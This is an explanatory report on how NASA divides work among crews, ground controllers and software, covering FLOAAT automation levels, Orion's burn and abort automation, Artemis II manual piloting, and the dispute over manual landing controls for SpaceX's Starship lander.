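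The second result is also ambiguous, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that Level 4 can't be built for that decision. Level 4 may have been too high, fuzzy logic may have been the wrong technique, or the project may have been too short to find a measurable substitute for the controller's score.

### Trust that grows, and judgement that stays

Hart's answer to the question of trust was to start at a level where a person can still check the results, and to raise it as people become familiar with the program. This agrees with Proud and colleagues' advice to use test projects to raise the trust limit. It also makes the recommended level 4 a starting point for a new program, and the right level could be higher a few years later.

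Others at Johnson Space Center were doing similar work. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2008) describe software that lets people choose whether a step in a crew procedure is done manually, so they can increase automation gradually. Ruiz and Hart, in *A Comparison between Orion Automated and Space Shuttle Rendezvous Techniques*, also expected NASA to adopt Orion's automation gradually, with safeguards.

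However, a controller who has seen the program give the right answer in dozens of ordinary rendezvous may check it less carefully when an unusual one comes along. The human backup at level 4 is useful only if the person keeps doing the ranking, which takes effort and will usually seem unnecessary. Greater trust therefore justifies a higher level only if the program has also handled difficult cases well.

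For the navigation score, more experience with the program would not help much, because the missing information is in the controller's head. Hart therefore wanted FLOAAT to treat subjective inputs and outputs as a possible limit on automation. The 2003 questionnaire came close with its "art versus science" question, which asked whether a function depends on "human fudge factors". But it was one ordinary question among many, and if all the trust questions counted equally, it could change the trust limit by only about 0.4 of a level. Good answers to other questions could easily outweigh it, even if the computer lacked an essential input. A cap, like the one for functions that people must be able to override, would fit the problem better.

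Designers could also divide the function further. Judging the quality of the navigation is arguably an orient function, and level 4 of the orient scale leaves interpretation to a person. The comparison with the boundaries could then be a separate decide function at level 4, much as Hart built it. This split would describe the prototype more accurately than a single rating of 2 or 4. The decision would still require some judgement, because someone has to weigh the severity against everything else the crew are doing.

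### What a stronger test would need

To find out whether level 4 is best, engineers would have to compare it with nearby levels. Flight controllers could use the same burn-delay program at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 in simulated rendezvous, while observers recorded their errors, time and propellant use. NASA could have run this comparison in the simulations it already used to rehearse its flight rules.

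The simulations would need cases where the controller and the program disagree. The program should be wrong in some of them, perhaps because a water dump has disturbed the Shuttle's path, and the controller should be wrong in others. If controllers caught more of the program's errors at level 3 than at level 4 and lost little time, the recommended level 4 would be too high. The engineers should write down such criteria before the trials, so that FLOAAT has a real chance of failing the test.

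They would also need a better model of what controllers do. *Fuzzy Logic Application for Modeling Man-in-the-Loop Space Shuttle Proximity Operations* (Brown, 1994) describes a fuzzy logic model that imitates a Shuttle pilot flying near the Station. Brown took the model's piloting rules and techniques from an analysis of how human pilots performed, and gave it the same sensory information a pilot would have. A similar study of flight controllers might have revealed the wider boundaries before Hart wrote his program.

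Researchers also need to measure trust. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski (2022) evaluated trust and usability in Playbook, a tool crews use to schedule their own activities. They argue that automated systems must support "appropriate crew trust", a stricter aim than getting people to accept the software. For the burn-delay program, researchers could check whether controllers relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

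The experts' cost predictions from the questionnaire would also need to be compared with what a project actually spent to finish the software. Hart's prototypes ran on a laptop and did not go through the testing that NASA requires for crewed flight, so they could not show whether automating either decision was worth the money.

Finally, someone other than FLOAAT's designers should choose the functions. The selection should cover all four types and a range of recommended levels, including some functions for which the tool recommended no change from the Shuttle. Results from enough functions would also provide the test cases that Proud and colleagues wanted for calibrating the scores.

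## How did Orion divide the work between crew, ground and software?

By 2009, two years after Hart finished his thesis, the Constellation programme had formally defined automation and autonomy, which he had tried to keep distinct. An automated function was one that software on the ground, on board or both could perform without human intervention or commands. People could still step in, but the function could not depend on them. Autonomy meant, as in FLOAAT, that a spacecraft and its crew could operate without communication, commands or control from Earth.

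The definition of automation has no intermediate levels, but Orion's designers still needed intermediate arrangements, so they provided commands that let people hold, block or take over what the software was doing.

Hart, one of the engineers working on this design, co-wrote *Orion GN&C Architecture for Increased Spacecraft Automation and Autonomy Capabilities* (King, Miotto and colleagues, 2008). The paper lists automated docking, ascent aborts and deorbit burns among the requirements that went beyond the Shuttle and the Station. Launch and entry changed less, because they leave people so little time that the Shuttle had already automated much of them. The larger change was in orbit, where NASA wanted Orion to fly without a crew, cope with a lost radio link and need less support from the ground.

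### How the software runs a flight

Orion's software divides a mission into phases, such as ascent or orbit. Each phase contains segments, such as coasting or a burn, and each segment contains activities, such as turning the spacecraft to face the correct direction. An activity sets the modes of the guidance, navigation and control programs. Engineers can therefore test one burn segment before the flight and reuse it for every burn, changing only details such as the ignition time and engine.

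In normal conditions the software can step through this sequence by itself. The crew and Mission Control can intervene in several ways:

- They can withhold "authority to proceed", a command that the software waits for before a critical event.
- They can inhibit an automatic activity and enable it again later.
- They can terminate an automatic sequence that is already running.
- They can command the steps themselves or fly by hand, then rejoin the automatic sequence at set points.

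The design also covered some emergencies. For example, if Orion fails to capture the docking port on its final approach to the Station, the software detects the failure, switches to a backout plan and flies the spacecraft away without permission. If the problem is solved, Orion resumes the approach only when the crew or the ground commands it.

FLOAAT had recommended that people and the computer both rank the abort plans. In the backout example, neither has to rank plans during the flight, because engineers have already matched the plan to the failure. The backout works like a flight rule that the computer carries out.

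### One burn, flown three ways

The same burn can involve people to three different degrees.

| | Automatic sequence | Manual commands | Hand flying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the burn segment | The software starts it once it has calculated the burn's targets | The crew or Mission Control command each activity | The crew work through the preparations themselves |
| Turning to the burn direction | The software commands the turn | A person enters the direction and the software makes the turn | An astronaut turns the spacecraft with a hand controller |
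| People needed | None | Someone on board or on the ground | Someone on board |

Shuttle crews configured the systems for each step by hand, but on Orion the crew's normal job became watching the software do it. In early reviews, astronauts preferred to watch a burn on the ordinary guidance displays and open the sequencing display only when they had to change something.

*Orion Burn Management, Nominal and Response to Failures* (Odegard, Goodman and colleagues, 2016) describes the automatic version in more detail. While the radio link works, Mission Control updates Orion's estimate of its position and velocity and sends it a trajectory to follow. Before each burn, the onboard software calculates the targets. Mission Control calculates its own for comparison and can substitute them. Orion then powers up the systems it needs, aligns its motion sensors, turns, positions its solar arrays and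 fires the engine.

Orion has much more autonomy in calculating its burns than Apollo did. Scarritt, Fill and Robinson explain in *Advances in Orion's On-Orbit Guidance and Targeting System Architecture* that Mission Control calculated every normal Apollo burn outside rendezvous and transmitted the result. Late in a Shuttle rendezvous, the ground and the vehicle both calculated the burn, and the vehicle's result took priority. Orion's designers used roughly the same arrangement for all the main burns after the spacecraft leaves for the Moon.

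The crew become involved again when the engine stops. If the remaining velocity error is too large, Orion can correct it automatically with its small thrusters, but only if the crew authorise it. The crew can instead make the correction themselves with the hand controller. According to Scarritt and colleagues, guidance keeps running until the crew are satisfied and move to the next activity.

### Where these controls fall on the act scale

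Authority to proceed corresponds to level 3 of the act scale, where the computer acts once a person approves. If the burn goes ahead without approval unless someone inhibits it before ignition, the arrangement is closer to level 4 or 5. The right to terminate a burn in progress resembles the override at level 6. Manual commands and hand flying belong near the bottom of the scale. Even in hand flying, software reads the pilot's controls and commands the thrusters, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*.

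Planners can choose different settings for different burns, and the crew can change them during the flight, so no single level describes an Orion burn. This flexibility avoids FLOAAT's limit of one pair of levels for each function.

Approval is also less simple than level 3 suggests, because Orion's flight plan includes burns behind the Moon, out of radio contact. On a flight without a crew, nobody can approve such a burn at ignition, so a controller has to approve it earlier. If a fault develops after that, the software has to catch it, even though a person formally authorised the burn.

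The resemblance to the act scale doesn't show that Orion's designers used FLOAAT, which the 2005 study had recommended to the programme. Odegard and colleagues don't cite FLOAAT or give any function a numbered level, and neither does *Historical Retrospective on Orion GNC Design*, a 2024 history by Orion engineers Gay, Dannemiller and colleagues. Both works cite a 2011 paper on automated sequencing that Hart co-wrote, so his ideas may have influenced the design without the numbered levels. Formal requirements documents would be a better place to look for the levels, but Orion could have adopted approval before action and the right to override without any scale, since both are common in engineering.

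### What the software does when a burn goes wrong

Orion has to handle a first failure by itself if that failure could be catastrophic. For burns, Odegard and colleagues list 15 failures that trigger an automatic response, including an engine failure, a spacecraft pointing in the wrong direction, guidance software that finds no solution, and a missing authority to proceed.

The software can respond in only six ways. It can cancel the burn, stop it, delay it, switch to less powerful engines, use targets that Mission Control sent earlier, or follow the last good steering commands and shut off the engine by timer. The engineers accepted that these would not always include the best response, because a larger set would have made the software more complicated.

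The right response also depends on how much the burn matters. A critical burn protects the crew or the vehicle and must happen at the planned opportunity. A mandatory burn is necessary for the mission, and a non-critical one can wait. Suppose the main engine's steering mechanism does not reach its position before ignition:

- For a non-critical burn, the software cancels, which gives people time to investigate.
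- For a mandatory or critical burn, it switches to eight smaller engines that do not need the mechanism.
- Once the main engine is firing, the software ignores signals from the mechanism and reacts only if the spacecraft's direction or rotation goes outside its limits.

The last rule stops a faulty signal from ending a good burn. Orion's crew and controllers can also block an automatic response in advance, as Challenger's crew did in 1985. The block applies to one burn at a time, so nobody has to remember to remove it afterwards.

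Engineers left other failures for people to handle. If Orion loses one of its nitrogen tanks, for example, the main engine may have only one start left. That start could be used for the next burn, but it might be wiser to save it for a later one. Software can easily detect the lost tank, but choosing between the burns requires considering the whole mission. With one exception, the engineers also left combinations of failures out of the automatic responses, much as the Shuttle's designers had done.

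The exception is the inertial measurement units. If two remaining units disagree, the software may be unable to tell which is right. Such a disagreement would normally require two failures, but its effect during a burn could be so severe that the engineers automated the response anyway.

### Bringing a crew home without contact

The requirement to return a crew safely after a permanent loss of communication did the most to increase Orion's autonomy. Gay and colleagues define this loss as no voice, no data, no commands from the ground and no tracking by ground stations. Several things would have to fail to cause it, but NASA wanted the capability for safety. Orion therefore needed to be able to find its position and calculate its burns without help from the ground.

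GPS does not work well enough near the Moon, so Orion carries a camera that photographs the Moon or Earth. The centre of the disc in the picture gives the direction to it, provided the software knows which way the camera is pointing. The size of the disc gives the distance:

distance = radius of the body / sin(half its apparent diameter)

The Moon's radius is about 1,737 kilometres, so if the Moon appears one degree wide, Orion is about 199,000 kilometres from its centre. An error of 1 per cent in the apparent width would put the estimate off by about 2,000 kilometres, so the engineers had to correct for tiny distortions in the lens. Orion makes this correction in flight by turning to photograph stars whose positions are known.

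Apollo astronauts took comparable sightings by eye with a sextant, and direction alone was accurate enough to get them home. Orion also needs to measure distance because it has to enter the atmosphere within narrower limits. To save mass, NASA had designed the heat shield with little margin, so the automatic navigation had to do more.

Once Orion has determined its position, a program called the burn plan manager supplies the data for the remaining burns. On Artemis I it could hold two complete plans, only one of them active. Mission Control could also set in advance which plan would take over if contact was lost. Odegard and colleagues describe a routine of sending up alternative plans before major events so that the spacecraft always has a recent one.

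The two-level targeter then adjusts the plan to the spacecraft's actual position. It starts with a set of waypoints that a more powerful optimisation program has calculated on the ground, each with a position, velocity and time. It proceeds as follows:

1. It changes the velocity at each waypoint until the path from one reaches the next.
2. It moves the waypoints in space and time to reduce the size of the burns and meet limits such as the angle at which Orion enters the atmosphere.
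3. Because the waypoints have moved, it recalculates the velocities and repeats the process until the changes are small enough.

Many adjustments could meet the limits, and the targeter picks the smallest at each pass. It doesn't search for the best overall trajectory, because the ground program that does so would demand too much of Orion's computers. If the targeter finds no solution, the burn plan manager uses the plan's stored targets. These may be out of date, but using them is better than skipping a critical burn.

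This fallback works only if the targeter's failure is evident. Odegard and colleagues did not include an automatic response in the primary software for the case where the targeter settles on bad targets. In normal flight, Mission Control's parallel calculation could reveal the mistake. After a loss of contact, only the crew or whatever backup was available on board could detect it.

Even this emergency return depends on Mission Control, which prepares the plans and waypoints before contact is lost. Orion's computer can then adapt a plan to the spacecraft's current position and carry it out.

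### What Artemis I certified

NASA launched Artemis I, the first flight of Orion around the Moon, on 16 November 2022 without a crew. Engineers had tested the optical navigation with simulations, photographs of the real sky, and a mobile phone that displayed artificial images of the Moon and Earth to the camera through a lens. They could not finish certifying it on the ground because, as Gay and colleagues explain, it still had to be tested on the outbound leg of the flight. If Orion had permanently lost contact before the navigation was shown to work, it would have had to dispose of itself safely instead of coming home.

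The camera system performed better than expected, and NASA certified it for the rest of the mission. Orion never lost contact permanently, so the flight didn't test the complete emergency return. But it did provide a test under real conditions where the result had consequences, which Hart's prototypes lacked.

A crewed Orion is also harder to navigate because its carbon dioxide removal equipment vents gas into space. Before Artemis II, Gay and colleagues reported that this venting would push the spacecraft noticeably off its path. They expected to need more than the three main ground stations to track even a normal flight. Artemis I had tested the optical navigation without that disturbance.

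### Jobs that stayed with people

Orion has three main navigation channels, each built around one inertial measurement unit, and operators can connect any sensor to any channel. If a sensor fails or malfunctions, the ground or crew have to rearrange the channels by manual command. If Orion lost contact with the ground, the crew would have to do this alone.

The same function can also belong to different parties on different flights. After splashdown, the crew or the software has to cut the parachute lines before the parachutes drag the capsule over. The software detects the impact from a jump in acceleration. It then waits one or two seconds before cutting the lines on an uncrewed flight, and longer on a crewed one so that the astronauts can cut them first. Gay and colleagues argue strongly that the crew should do it, because an astronaut can easily tell that the capsule has landed, while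 software that cut the lines in mid-air would kill everyone on board. The crewed version is close to level 2 of the act scale, with the computer as a backup.

Launch aborts, by contrast, were to be more automated on Artemis II than on Artemis I. On Artemis I, the launch escape system was inactive, and only Mission Control could start the other kinds of abort. The plan for Artemis II enabled automatic aborts and also let the crew or people on the ground start one. This agrees with the 2003 tool's recommendation for pad aborts, but it's weak support for the tool, because designers have little choice but to automate the response to an exploding rocket.

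If all the primary flight computers fail, a different computer running independently written software takes over. NASA says this backup can complete critical burns and re-entry without the primary system. The crew can also take manual control at any time, but the design does not rely on them to do so whenever the computers fail.

### Flying Orion by hand

Astronauts first flew aboard Orion on Artemis II, which left for the Moon in April 2026. Before the mission, NASA said that large engine burns would be automatic and that the crew would test the spacecraft's manual handling near another object. The crew began that test about three hours after launch, using the rocket's discarded upper stage as a mock docking target.

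Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes how Orion turned around automatically and stopped about 300 feet from the stage. Victor Glover, the pilot, then took the hand controller and flew to within about 30 feet. He backed away and repeated the exercise with a second target on the side of the stage. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the test took about 70 minutes and ended with an automatic burn to move Orion away.

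Glover found the spacecraft precise and quick to respond in pitch and yaw, but "very, very slow" in roll. At a press conference after the flight, he said Orion "flew better than the sim in all areas", according to Aerospace America. These are only one trained pilot's comments, but they establish that a crew could position Orion accurately by hand. Determining whether people or software would make the better approach would require an automatic approach to the same target for comparison.

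Hand flying also kept the whole crew busy. While Glover flew, commander Reid Wiseman read the procedures, and Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen watched the stage through the window and tracked its distance. Some of this work was probably for the test, but it still suggests how much work the software would have to do to meet NASA's earlier requirement for operation by a single astronaut.

On the fourth day, Koch and Hansen carried out a further piloting test in deep space, flying Orion for 41 minutes in two thruster modes. One controlled both rotation and movement in every direction, and the other was simpler, with three degrees of freedom. Wiseman and Glover were to repeat the exercise later. CBS News' *Artemis II astronauts head for home, wrapping up final tests and experiments* reports that NASA wanted to see how precisely pilots and non-pilots could manoeuvre, because it was considering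 opening the commander and pilot seats to a wider range of astronauts. But NASA dropped the manual piloting test planned for the eighth day (NASA, 2026), so it appears not to have completed the second half of that comparison.

Automation had not obviously reduced the number of people on the ground. Although Orion can return without help from the ground, NASA (2026) counted more than 300 people supporting Artemis II from the Orion Mission Evaluation Room alone, where they monitored the spacecraft's systems. A first crewed flight needs more engineers than a routine one, so later flights may still bring the hoped-for reduction in ground staff.

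### Docking on Artemis III

Orion has not yet docked with another spacecraft. NASA (2026) plans to send four astronauts to low Earth orbit in 2027 on Artemis III to test operations with future Moon landers. EconoTimes' *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion Ahead of 2027 Orbital Tests* (2026) reports that the mission is planned to last 14 days.

Orion is to dock first with a test version of Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander and then with SpaceX's Starship. It will be the active vehicle both times, approaching the lander. Under the 2009 design, crews on early missions were expected to have manual piloting available alongside the automation during the final approach, and Glover's test gives NASA some evidence that crews could use it.

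After Orion docks with Blue Moon, NASA will have Orion's software control the joined spacecraft, and up to two astronauts will enter Blue Moon. When Orion is docked with Starship, Starship's computer will control both vehicles while the whole crew stays in Orion.

FLOAAT's autonomy scale cannot describe an arrangement in which Starship is in control, because it divides authority only between the ground and the spacecraft. The Constellation definition likewise treated Mission Control as the outside source of commands. With Starship in control, Orion could need nothing from Earth and still depend on a computer its crew cannot reach. A requirement for this part of the flight would have to specify which vehicle is in control, who may override it, and from where.

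## How does NASA set autonomy for landers, distant crews and rovers?

NASA's safety rules for crewed spacecraft cover who may override a computer, but don't use numbered levels. They list what people must be able to do, such as steer the spacecraft by hand, and let each programme decide how much the software does the rest of the time.

Human rating is NASA's process for establishing that a vehicle is safe enough to carry people. NPR 8705.2, NASA's rulebook for human rating, governs Orion. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) is a separate standard that repeats the rulebook's technical requirements unchanged. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) gives closely matching rules for the other vehicles that will carry astronauts beyond low Earth orbit, including lunar landers.

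The 2023 standard separates automation from autonomy in the same way as FLOAAT.

### What the crew must be able to do

Three of the rules concern the division of work between the crew and the software:

- The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system if the mission needs it, or if it would prevent a catastrophe or an abort.
- They must be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
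- They must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand.

The most exact rule requires that the crew be able to steer the spacecraft onto any path its flight control system can achieve. NASA considers a separate control system the most robust solution, because it bypasses failures in the main one. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight control system directly. "Limiting the crew to choices presented by the automated guidance function" does not meet the requirement.

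Suppose a lander's software offers three landing sites and the pilot sees boulders at all of them. To meet the requirement, the lander must let her steer towards a fourth site. If she can only pick from the list, the lander fails, even though a human made the final choice.

The software may still fly the whole descent if nobody intervenes. The rule therefore sets only the lowest level of automation that the crew must be able to reach, not the normal level. FLOAAT recommended a normal level but no minimum.

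Bayt also argues for keeping people able to intervene because, even after thorough testing, it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour left. The vehicle therefore needs a way to limit the damage. How it does so depends on the phase of flight and how quickly the hazard takes effect.

Speed also explains the exceptions. During roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, a pilot could only follow the same narrow path as the guidance system, so manual control would have no benefit. If a launch vehicle is about to fail catastrophically, NASA requires the spacecraft to start the abort automatically. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start one, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

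A spacecraft that the crew can steer may still be too hard to fly. The rules therefore require a rating of 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale when the flight controls are working normally. That scale was the model for the 2003 questionnaire.

A spacecraft must be able to perform a function without help from Earth if losing that function would be catastrophic. A lander must also be able to abort its descent and reach another spacecraft without help from the ground. Bayt allows an exception for hazards that develop slowly when the crew have a vehicle nearby that can take them home.

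Both documents still leave each programme to decide how much control the crew has over each function. They give the example of an engine's propellant valves, which an astronaut probably could not operate one by one. A throttle that moves several valves together would let the astronaut control the thrust while the computer controls the valves.

### The dispute over landing Starship

SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander to carry astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface. The companies will own the landers and sell NASA the landings, so NASA sets requirements but does not control every design decision. In March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal auditor, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about manual control of Starship, SpaceX's lander.

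The audit, as ArcaMax quotes it, describes a disagreement over whether SpaceX "is meeting the intent" of the requirement. It also calls manual control a key element of the lander's human rating and part of an essential strategy for crew survival.

*NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026) quotes a passage of the audit that refers to SpaceX's "stated acknowledgment and commitment" to meeting the requirement. The same passage reports that NASA's tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend".

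The two sides therefore disagree about what would satisfy the rule. If a design let astronauts redirect the computer to any of several landing sites, someone could reasonably say that it met the rule's purpose, because the crew would have real influence over the landing. It would still fall short of NASA's stated minimum if they could not bypass the guidance.

SpaceX also has a precedent in Crew Dragon, its capsule for taking astronauts to the Space Station, for which NASA waived the manual control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports the auditors' answer that SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before the capsule carried astronauts. The Starship lander will have no such record before its first crewed flight.

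Each company must first land a vehicle on the Moon with nobody aboard. This will provide some evidence about the automatic landing system, but much less than years of cargo flights would. The test vehicles may leave out life-support equipment and, in SpaceX's case, the elevator, so they may not weigh the same as the landers that carry crews. A landing without astronauts also can't test whether astronauts are able to take over.

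Starship's height makes the choice harder. It stands 171 feet tall, and the auditors warn that it could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. A pilot might notice a slope or rock that the sensors had missed, but a clumsy correction close to the ground could topple a vehicle that the software would have landed upright. The Cooper–Harper requirement addresses the risk of a clumsy correction, provided that SpaceX builds the manual controls and pilots test them.

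Apollo commanders steered the last part of each lunar landing. An automatic landing moves that work from an astronaut to a computer in the same vehicle, which increases automation without changing autonomy. People can therefore agree that the work belongs on board but disagree about how much to automate it.

The auditors were most concerned about timing. If the two sides do not agree on a solution before the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design, the result "may lock in automation as the only available landing method". Avoiding that would require late, expensive changes. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to keep to the schedule.

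Under Bayt's rules, the NASA official in charge of exploration systems would have to endorse such a waiver. NASA's safety chief, chief engineer, chief medical officer and the director of Johnson Space Center, or their delegates, would also have to concur. The auditors recommended that NASA study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

Blue Origin had not yet made key decisions about manual control when the auditors reported. Creech, in *NASA's Human Landing System*, lists a critical design review for the company's 2028 landing mission as a future milestone, so Blue Origin may have more room to include manual controls in the design from the start.

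NASA OIG's later *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* again reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed. NASA plans the first landing for early 2028 and has not chosen the lander. It will wait until testing shows which lander is the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Working manual controls could be one difference between the landers.

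### Waiting 41 minutes for an answer

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so controllers on Earth can follow a lunar landing almost as it happens. The delay to another planet is long enough to change which work they can do at all:

one-way delay = distance / speed of light

When Mars is 360 million kilometres away, a radio signal travelling at 300,000 kilometres per second takes 20 minutes to reach Earth. Watson, Johnson and Trevino use this one-way delay in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* and give a response time of 41 minutes. The signals take 40 of those minutes, which leaves people on Earth about one minute to decide.

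Suppose signals take 20 minutes to travel each way between a spacecraft and Earth, and the cabin, at sea-level pressure (about 101 kilopascals), starts losing one kilopascal a minute at noon. Mission Control sees the first drop at 12:20. If a controller identifies the leak from those 20-minute-old readings and sends instructions within a minute, the instructions arrive at 12:41, when the cabin has lost about two-fifths of its air.

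An approval or veto from Earth would take just as long to arrive, so an urgent function can't use levels 3 or 4 of the act scale unless the person giving it is on board. Planning next week's exercise sessions could stay on Earth, because nobody needs the plan within the hour.

A designer can therefore compare two times. Work has to move aboard if

time before harm < 2 × one-way delay + time to decide

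This calculation determines how much autonomy a function needs, but not how much automation. An astronaut could find and seal the leak, or software could close a hatch. Watson and colleagues expect software to do most of the work, because a small crew cannot manage power, life support, propulsion and every other system on a complex spacecraft. They would involve the crew directly when a situation threatened the mission or somebody's life.

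Watson and colleagues expect urgent decisions to be made aboard once the spacecraft is two light-minutes (about 36 million kilometres) from Earth, when a response takes five minutes. Beyond five light-minutes, they call for fully autonomous systems. These thresholds seem too simple to apply to every function, because a fire cannot wait five minutes while a slow loss of battery capacity can wait much longer. They acknowledge that there is little data on fully autonomous spacecraft operations and that experiments so far have had mixed results.

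### Crews that did Mission Control's work

In an experiment published in 2013 and summarised by Frank, NASA tested how communication delays affect a crew. Crews and flight controllers worked through simulated missions in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, with scenarios that included routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The researchers delayed communications by 1.2 to 5 seconds to simulate missions to the Moon, 50 seconds for an asteroid near Earth and 300 seconds for Mars.

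The researchers ran each combination of scenario and delay in two ways. In one, people worked much as they do on the Space Station. In the other, they had software for planning and fault management, better displays, and new procedures for communicating across the delay.

Mental workload generally rose with the delay for both crews and controllers. The new tools and procedures reduced it for both groups and made their activities easier to coordinate. This is better evidence than Hart's prototypes provided, because people did the same work with and without the help. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. Their longest delay was also only five minutes, compared with 20 in the Mars example. It would have been useful to know how often each group made the right decision, because reducing workload does not always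 improve performance.

NASA then tried moving real work to the Space Station's crew. The table uses Frank's division of mission control into monitoring, planning, execution and fault management.

| Demonstration | Work that moved | From | To | Size of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water-quality analyser | Monitoring, planning and fault management | Support teams on the ground | Astronauts with decision-support software | 22 data items, 10 planning constraints, 70 possible faults |
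| Crew laptops | Monitoring and fault management | Support teams on the ground | Astronauts with decision-support software | 161 data items |
| Experiment rack, first trial | Execution, with fault detection and recovery | Three flight controllers | Software that the ground started | 59 commands, 236 data items |
| Experiment rack, second trial | Starting and monitoring the software | The ground | Astronauts | The same procedure |

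The trial with the water analyser and the laptops lasted seven months, and crews managed the equipment 22 times. The software processed data continuously and gave the astronauts diagrams, system descriptions and data displays that normally only the ground would have. This access matters for the observe scale because a crew cannot take over a decision if the readings go only to Houston.

The crew and the software together managed the water analyser successfully 88 per cent of the time. It was the only system for which researchers knew the correct answers. The result is encouraging for a first attempt with equipment that specialists normally manage. It would not be good enough for a function whose failure could kill the crew, and NASA sensibly avoided such functions. The combined figure also does not distinguish bad advice from the software from the astronauts' misuse of good advice.

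In the first trial with the experiment rack, ground controllers could power up and configure the rack with a single action. Software handled the detailed steps, but the controllers kept the authority. In the second trial, an astronaut started and monitored the same software, which increased autonomy without making the procedure more automated.

Even after execution moved aboard, flight controllers still did the planning by choosing when the astronauts would do the activity. NASA was extending the work so that the crew would also schedule the activity within its constraints. Moving one kind of work at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

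The rack's software used Timeliner, the Station's program for running sequences of commands. Timeliner scripts resemble English closely enough that people with little programming experience can follow them. This suited the job, which was mostly turning flight controllers' existing procedures into a program, and it should make the automation easier for its users to check.

NASA tested a program for diagnosing faults across a whole spacecraft, called ACAWS (Advanced Caution and Warning System), on data from Orion's first test flight in 2014. Running on a laptop and updating once a second, it could detect about 3,500 kinds of failure from some 2,500 measurements. Flight controllers judged that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures faster and respond more accurately. NASA later adapted it to run on a flight computer, with a model of about 5,000 faults, partly in case a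 crew lost contact with Earth.

The controllers' favourable opinion supports using ACAWS as an aid. It is weaker evidence that a crew could rely on the diagnosis with nobody on Earth to question it. The main change to the program was the kind of computer it ran on, and NASA would still have to decide who acts on its findings.

### Looking after an empty habitat

If the crew leave, any work still done aboard has to be automated. According to Frank, Gateway, NASA's planned station near the Moon, would have a crew of four for only a few months each year. While empty, it had to be able to operate for up to 21 days without communication from the ground.

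Frank's team built a program to manage such a habitat and tested it with simulated power, life-support and other systems. The program combined three kinds of software, which worked in a cycle:

1. A planner scheduled when each piece of equipment could use power over the next two hours. It kept within limits on total energy and peak demand, as well as rules such as not leaving a particular system off for more than 30 minutes.
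2. A second program carried out the schedule by sending commands.
3. Fault-management software checked for failures. The planner calculated a new schedule every five minutes, or sooner if something broke.

For example, if part of the power supply failed while the habitat was in the Earth's or Moon's shadow, the planner could postpone a low-priority load to keep the air system running, without anyone's approval. On the 2003 scales, all four types of function would be at or near level 8 while there was no radio contact, because nobody could see the displays or override the commands.

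The main test covered 55 minutes in darkness. The software monitored 208 measurements, could respond to 159 faults, and managed plans of 312 steps for 13 pieces of equipment. The team ran eight scenarios, some normal and some with faults, and later increased the equipment to 24 items and the operating rules to about 50. The tests showed that the parts could work together, but 55 minutes is less than a five-hundredth of 21 days. A longer test could reveal slow problems, such as a drifting sensor or a schedule that gradually drains the batteries.

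The program that carried out the schedule always behaved the same way given the same inputs in the same order, and engineers could formally check its logic. In the 2003 questionnaire, such predictability was a condition for a high level of automation. It is especially useful in an empty habitat, because engineers can investigate a failure by replaying what happened.

Some work in an empty habitat involves handling objects. Frank's group had a robot arm move test tubes in a mock-up of a Station laboratory, using plans of 50 to 70 actions. The plans included sending data to the ground and waiting for permission to continue, which corresponds to level 3 of the act scale. This works if the experiment can safely wait, but the same robot would need more autonomy to deal with a leaking pipe.

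NASA's human-rating rules require that people on Earth or in another spacecraft be able to monitor and control an unoccupied vehicle when the mission or crew safety depends on it (Bayt). The rules do not require constant contact, so software must manage the vehicle during the gaps, and people can intervene when the link returns.

The case for automation is clearer in an uncrewed habitat than in a lander. The computer would not be replacing a pilot's judgement, and without it, either a crew must stay on board or nobody will respond. Designers can also program simple, safe responses, such as switching off an experiment, that would not be available halfway through a landing.

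### Planning a drive on Mars

Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover, has no crew and works under the same signal delay, so nobody on Earth can steer it like a remote-controlled car. Human planners at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California normally study the terrain, choose a series of waypoints and send the route to the rover.

In December 2025 the laboratory had a generative AI model do this planning for two drives. The model used orbital images and ground-slope data to choose the waypoints. Engineers checked the resulting commands with a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. The model ran on Earth, and the rover's own navigation software controlled the wheels on Mars.

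A computer on the ground had therefore taken over choosing the route from human planners. This automated more of the planning but did not change the rover's autonomy. Signal delay justifies the onboard navigation software, but not the use of an AI model to choose waypoints, since the planners had time to do that themselves. The model was meant to reduce their workload and eventually make longer drives practical.

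The arrangement resembled level 3 of the act scale because engineers could reject the route before the rover moved. Two successful drives are evidence that the model and its checkers could together produce a safe route. To judge whether it could safely reduce the checking, the laboratory would need to know how often engineers had to correct the model's routes and how serious the mistakes would have been.

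## Are numbered levels a good way to divide the work?

NASA's human-rating rules do not use numbered levels, and some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think other designers should drop them too. A 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* presented both sides of the debate. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists three complaints discussed in the opening paper: designers should never use some of the levels, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question.

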